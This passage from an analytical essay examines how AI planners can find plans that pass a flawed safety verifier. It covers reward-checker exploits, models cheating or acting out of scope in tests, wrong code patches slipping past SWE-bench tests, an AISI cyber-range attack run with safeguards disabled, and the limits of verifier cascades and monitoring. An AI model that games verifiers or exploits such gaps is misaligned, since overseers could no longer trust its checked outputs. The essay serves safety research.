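Recent generations differ most clearly in how long they can work productively. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weaknesses, then asked models to gain control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

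The attack was the assigned task here, so the result is evidence of ability, not of rule-breaking. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders opposed them. A configuration mistake also gave the models easier access to the network than AISI intended.

A planner that can test ideas and build tools for 40 hours can find plans that would almost never appear in a single sample. If one of those plans exploits a flaw in the verifier, tests with the previous model may not reveal the danger. Running time is also a poor measure of how hard a planner pushes, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time to reach the same goal. Operators who limit a planner's running time may therefore have to shorten the limit with each new model.

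### Broken rules and safety margins

Rates of cheating and out-of-scope action measure how often models break rules. A boundary solution obeys every rule that the verifier checks, so these rates do not measure how close a plan comes to a verified limit.

Suppose one grid planner cheats in 10% of its tests but usually proposes loads near 0.60. Another never cheats, but it returns a load of 1.00 when the operator asks for as much power as the verifier allows, and every plan it releases is unsafe. To detect this, the operator would have to record the margin in each accepted plan and compare it with the possible error in the limit.

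The rates also include behaviour that a sound verifier would stop. Many rules in these tests were written instructions that no software enforced. In a guaranteed-safe system, a plan that broke a rule in the specification would fail the check, however hard the planner had searched for it. A planner that tended to look for forbidden shortcuts would do harm only if it found a plan in the gap.

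## Whether weak optimization makes the boundary worry smaller or larger

When a planner barely searches, the danger depends almost entirely on what fraction of the plans it would propose anyway fall in the gap.

A generator can be weak because it is under little pressure to score highly or because it lacks skill. Low pressure usually makes false accepts rarer, but lack of skill can make them more common.

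### Where low pressure helps

Low pressure protects an operator when the base distribution rarely produces plans in the gap, as with the untrained grid planner. A generator trained to imitate people who keep a margin might have such a base distribution. If engineers load their lines to about 0.60 of capacity, a model trained on their plans will rarely propose loading them to 0.95, even if nobody knows that the true limit is 0.90.

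*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates a main system's incentive to exploit its helper as low under imitation learning and high under reinforcement learning, though these ratings are subjective. It also notes that imitation learning reaches only about human performance. If nobody has done a task, a planner has no human safety margins to copy.

Rare flaws are also harder for a generator to learn during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that reward language models. In one experiment it describes, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted wrong answers with a certain feature. The damage depended on how often the model showed that feature before training and on how much reward the feature added. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%,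 compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Random errors did much less harm. One model reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%. A verifier with a wrong limit accepts the same dangerous plan every time, so the generator can learn this error, and it may fail to do so only because it seldom proposes such plans.

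### A weak generator on a hard task

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a generator's plans is acceptable, and one in 100,000 is unacceptable but passes the verifier. If the verifier also passes every acceptable plan, about 9% of the plans it accepts are unacceptable. On a harder task, where only one plan in a million is acceptable but false accepts are as common as before, that share rises to about 91%.

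Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the general formula. If α is the share of plans that are truly acceptable and ε is the chance that the verifier accepts an unacceptable one, then

false share of accepted plans = (1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

The table keeps ε at one in 100,000 and varies the generator's skill.

| Truly acceptable plans | Average draws until one passes | False share of accepted plans |
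|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91,000 | 91% |

Even if the operator never ranks the plans, false accepts dominate as soon as good plans become rarer than the verifier's mistakes.

Rao and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then asked human experts to judge a sample of the accepted answers. The experts rejected 28% when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Rao and colleagues call these answers lucky guesses, which reach the right result by faulty reasoning. A language model that judged the same samples found only about a quarter as many false passes as the experts.

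An operator might respond by adding more verifiers and releasing only the plans that all of them accept. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows how little this may achieve. In one example, half of all candidate answers are correct, and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks erred independently, 0.2% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. If the verdicts of any two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%. The wrong answers that pass the early checks tend to be ones that every check accepts, so each later check removes fewer.

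Some errors may get past every check. If these make up a tenth of all wrong answers in Han's example, at least 9% of the released answers will be wrong, however many checks the operator adds. If all the verifiers share a world model, a false accept caused by an error in that model will get past all of them. In that case, 91% of accepted plans on the hardest task in the table would still be false after a hundred checks. Han recommends checks that differ from the generator and from one another, for example by relying on different evidence.

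A more skilled generator creates fewer opportunities for false accepts, unless its developers trained it on the verifier's output and so taught it the verifier's mistakes.

### Edges in many dimensions

A plan chosen at random can also land near a limit, simply because plans with many parts have many ways to be near one. Shrinking a ball to 95% of its radius shrinks it in every direction, so in d dimensions its volume falls to 0.95ᵈ of the original. The outer 5% of the radius therefore holds a share of the volume equal to

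1 − 0.95ᵈ

This is about 10% in two dimensions, 40% in ten and 99.4% in a hundred.

The same formula applies to a grid with 100 lines if the planner draws each load independently and uniformly between 0 and the verified limit of 1.00. At least one load is above 0.95 in 99.4% of these plans. If the true limit is 0.90 on every line, almost every plan is unsafe, even though the planner has not searched.

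Real plans are unlikely to spread so evenly. If each of the 100 loads instead follows the untrained planner's normal distribution, about 12% of accepted plans put at least one line in the gap. This is much less than 99%, but almost a hundred times the risk with a single line. If the loads also rise and fall together with demand, they behave more like one load than a hundred, and the risk falls further.

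The danger also depends on how many limits are wrong. If only one of the 100 lines has a wrong limit, an evenly spread plan is dangerous 10% of the time, because a load close to a correct limit does no harm. Having many dimensions is most dangerous when a single mistake, such as a formula that slightly underestimates temperature, affects all the limits.

Researchers have seen this problem in Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of an unknown function and uses it to choose where to test next. According to *BOCK* (2018), test points in high dimensions lie mostly near the boundary and far from one another. The model is therefore most uncertain near the boundary, and the method tends to test there because it favours uncertain regions. A planner that seeks unfamiliar plans could likewise reach an edge without expecting a higher score there. *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable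 Bayesian Optimization* (2018) notes that people usually choose the range of each setting so that the best value is not near either end, and proposes building this belief into the search.

Where a search starts affects how much of it happens near the boundary. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) warns that a search based on evenly spread samples will concentrate near the boundary. By contrast, *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) describes how a common way of fitting the statistical model makes the search test almost only points close to the best one so far. A language model that edits a known good plan probably behaves more like the second search, and it would keep that plan's margins in the parts it leaves alone.

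Stopping a search early may not keep it away from the edges either. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In these terms, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and average reward rises steadily in one direction. A learner that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement may cross the interior once, but it then travels along the boundary, so it can be on a face long before it reaches the maximum. Most of these faces are limits on what is possible in the environment, and only some would be safety limits, such as a cap on average cost. Real training follows this path only roughly.

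### Pressure that builds up across runs

A developer who measures one run at a time can miss pressure that comes from many runs together. The simplest case is a system with many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that if request i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

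The danger often comes from a few requests. Suppose that one request in 10,000 describes an unusual situation in which the planner has a 10% chance of proposing a plan in the gap, and that all other requests are harmless. A test with 1,000 requests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing an unsafe plan, while a million requests in real use would produce about ten.

Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate the chance of a harmful output for each test request, then extrapolate from the highest of these. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise uses estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to model the risk in the rest. Both methods require testers to recognize harmful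 outputs. But a plan in the gap has passed the verifier, so testers would need some other way to know that it is unsafe.

People can also add selection that the software doesn't perform. Suppose the grid operator draws one plan a day for a year and then reuses the one that earned the most. This is best-of-365, which applies 4.9 nats of pressure and gives a 38% chance that the chosen plan is unsafe. The planner's log would not show this selection, because every entry would record a single draw with no ranking.

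The effects of training on past successes add up in the same way. Suppose developers keep the 10% of accepted plans with the highest loads, train the planner to imitate them, and repeat with the new planner. If the imitation is exact, each round makes any plan at most ten times as likely and adds at most 2.3 nats relative to the previous model. The unsafe share of accepted plans rises from 0.13% to 1.3% after one round, 13% after two and 100% after three. An engineer who compared each version only with the previous one would see the same modest change every time.

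Even without ranking, training on rare passes can change a generator substantially. Rao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the KL divergence needed for a model to reliably produce what it used to find only once in N attempts. Reaching 90% success requires at least 2.2 nats if the model used to succeed once in 16 attempts, and at least 5.9 nats if it used to succeed once in 1,000. In their experiments with a small Llama model, collecting training examples from 16 attempts per problem instead of two tripled their number but lowered the average score after training from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses among the extra examples.

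A verifier that plays no part in training can still shape the generator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of developers who use a check to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings. The generators they keep are then selected partly for passing the check, much as researchers can overfit to a test set by consulting it too often.

Retries matter less when the gap is easy to find. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, an attacker tried to get software patches known to be wrong past the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep revising. It therefore found nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses without repeated search, although an ordinary generator, unlike this attacker, would not be trying to cheat.

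### How weakness can hide the gap

A weak generator may make a poor verifier look good. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 language models acting as verifiers with 15 acting as generators. The verifiers accepted most correct answers from every generator, but they caught far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger generators. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their mistakes easier to catch, while strong generators carried an early mistake consistently through the rest of the argument, so the wrong answer looked sound.

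Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so its false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. A stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes, and users are better off only if that reduction outweighs the verifier's higher false-accept rate. If the verifier accepts correct answers equally often from both generators, and the weaker one is right half the time, the stronger one must be right at least 72% of the time, or a larger share of accepted answers will be wrong.

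A coherent style doesn't affect a proof checker, but the checker's gaps can still be harder to detect when the generator is weak. Weak generators fail mostly by breaking rules that the verifier enforces, so testers see few accepted plans. Suppose testers examine 1,000 plans and find no false accepts. If 9% of the plans pass, as with the weakest model in *FrontierOR*, testers have seen only 90 accepted plans and can't rule out that 3% of accepted plans are false accepts. If 69% pass, as with the strongest model, they have seen 690 and can rule out a rate above about 0.4%.

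The statement given to a proof checker can also contain loopholes. Gupta and Joshi mention an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks, including formal statements that were true for trivial reasons. A stronger prover may quickly find a loophole that a weak one might never find.

Han argues that testers must measure false-accept rates on the generator's own errors, because a verifier that catches random mistakes well may still miss the ones this generator tends to make. A safety case for a guaranteed-safe system would therefore need new tests whenever the generator changes, even if the verifier, world model and specification stay the same.

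### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

If weak optimization protects only up to a point, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance. They define the error as the difference between the score a system is optimized for and what its developers want. In the mathematical results they build on, strong optimization stays useful if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, but eventually becomes useless or harmful if extreme errors are more common. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so on this view they can't know how common extreme errors are or how much optimization is safe. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimization, which they could impose by stopping training early or restricting the size of models.

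The argument starts from the claim that no trained model fully achieves its objective. Maier and colleagues divide the shortfall into three parts: the model can't represent the best solution, its training data are incomplete, and training stops before finding the best fit. The claim is sound, but the shortfall does not always make optimization more dangerous. As they note, only incomplete data change what the model is trained to do. The other two parts make the model worse at doing what it is trained to do, which helps if the objective is wrong. The error from incomplete training can also be negative, although they treat it as never negative, because a model that stops training early sometimes does better on new cases than one that fits its data exactly.

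They also claim that every objective will misstate what people want. This is convincing for a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general. A safety specification is easier to get right, because it can leave out most of what people want as long as it rules out unacceptable harm. A load limit of 0.80 doesn't account for the price or reliability of electricity, but staying under it prevents overheating if the true limit is 0.90.

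The weakest step is the inference that a learner that doesn't know the error exactly can't know where to stop. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Karwowski and colleagues show that a bound on the error can be enough to know when to stop. They treat the proxy reward and the true reward as directions in the space of policies. If the angle between them is at most θ, any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. For example, if θ is 30°, a learner can safely continue as long as each step stays within 60° of the proxy's direction, even though it never learns the true reward.

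Their experiments also suggest that a breaking point is not inevitable. They generated 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, true rewards and flawed rewards. As optimization increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations, and never fell below an earlier peak in the rest. These environments were far simpler than anything a general-purpose AI would face, and average reward is a poor guide to rare disasters.

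An operator may only need to find a safe point before the breaking point. If testers check 300,000 random plans from a fixed generator and find none in the gap, they can be 95% confident that best-of-100 will choose an unsafe plan at most once in a thousand times. If the true breaking point is far beyond 100 draws, the operator gives up some useful search.

This works only for the generator the testers examined, and only for harms they can recognize. So Maier and colleagues are largely right about open-ended tasks and future models, but their claim is too strong for a fixed generator doing a narrow job.

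### How far designers can close the gap

The generator's strength matters only if a gap remains, and Andrew Dickson doubts that designers can close it for the most serious AI threats. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that models of the physical world only approximate it. Engineers used formal tools to verify the onboard software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this did not guarantee anything about the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so flawless software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

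He considers biology much harder. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about that body's starting condition, which nobody can collect.

If Dickson is right, the gap in such fields affects the middle of the verified safe set as well as its edges. A plan in the middle, with a wide margin on every modelled limit, could do harm through a process the model omits. A planner that avoids extremes would then be safer only if ordinary plans were less likely than extreme ones to set off that process.

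Replying to this and other criticisms of guaranteed-safe AI, Nora Ammann says that a world model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the value, and a proof can rely on that bound as long as it is true. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. A system that rejected every sequence encoding such a protein would also reject some useful gene therapies.

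How much harm these rejections do depends on the generator. In the earlier example with ten good plans for each false accept, suppose a stricter model rejects 90% of the good plans but only half of the false accepts. If the operator keeps drawing until a plan passes, the share of released plans that are false accepts rises from 9% to 33%. A stricter model lowers this share only if it rejects a larger fraction of the false accepts than of the good plans.

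Ammann would also monitor systems in use and switch to a more cautious controller if events differ from the model's predictions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring makes sense if designers expect some mismatch between the model and events. It can stop a plan that goes wrong slowly and visibly, but not harm that is immediate or that no sensor measures.

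The two sides disagree less about scope than their conclusions suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not think it suits chatbots. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles, because a verifier can't rule out effects that nobody has modelled. Her defence limits both the task and the strength of the generator. Designers may be able to close the gap for a power grid by setting conservative limits. Neither she nor Dickson expects a proof to close it for a chatbot, whose safety would still depend on which plans the generator tends to produce.

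The table compares the main cases.

| Generator | Source of the gap | Effect of more pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people who keep margins | Limit set slightly too high | Risk starts low and rises at most in proportion to the number of draws |
| Unskilled, on a hard task | Occasional mistakes by the verifier | More attempts yield more accepted plans, many of them false; more skill reduces the false share if the verifier's error rate stays the same |
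| Samples evenly across many settings | One error that affects every limit | Little change, because most plans are already unsafe |
| Trains repeatedly on its highest-scoring accepted plans | Error that recurs for the same kind of plan | Risk can multiply with each round |
| Serves many users | Unusual requests that the model gets wrong | Unsafe plans accumulate with use, even if no single run searches harder |
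| Finds the exact maximum | Limit set too high in the direction that raises the score | None, because every plan is already at the limit |
| Any of these | None, because the verified limits are conservative and cover every serious harm | No added danger |
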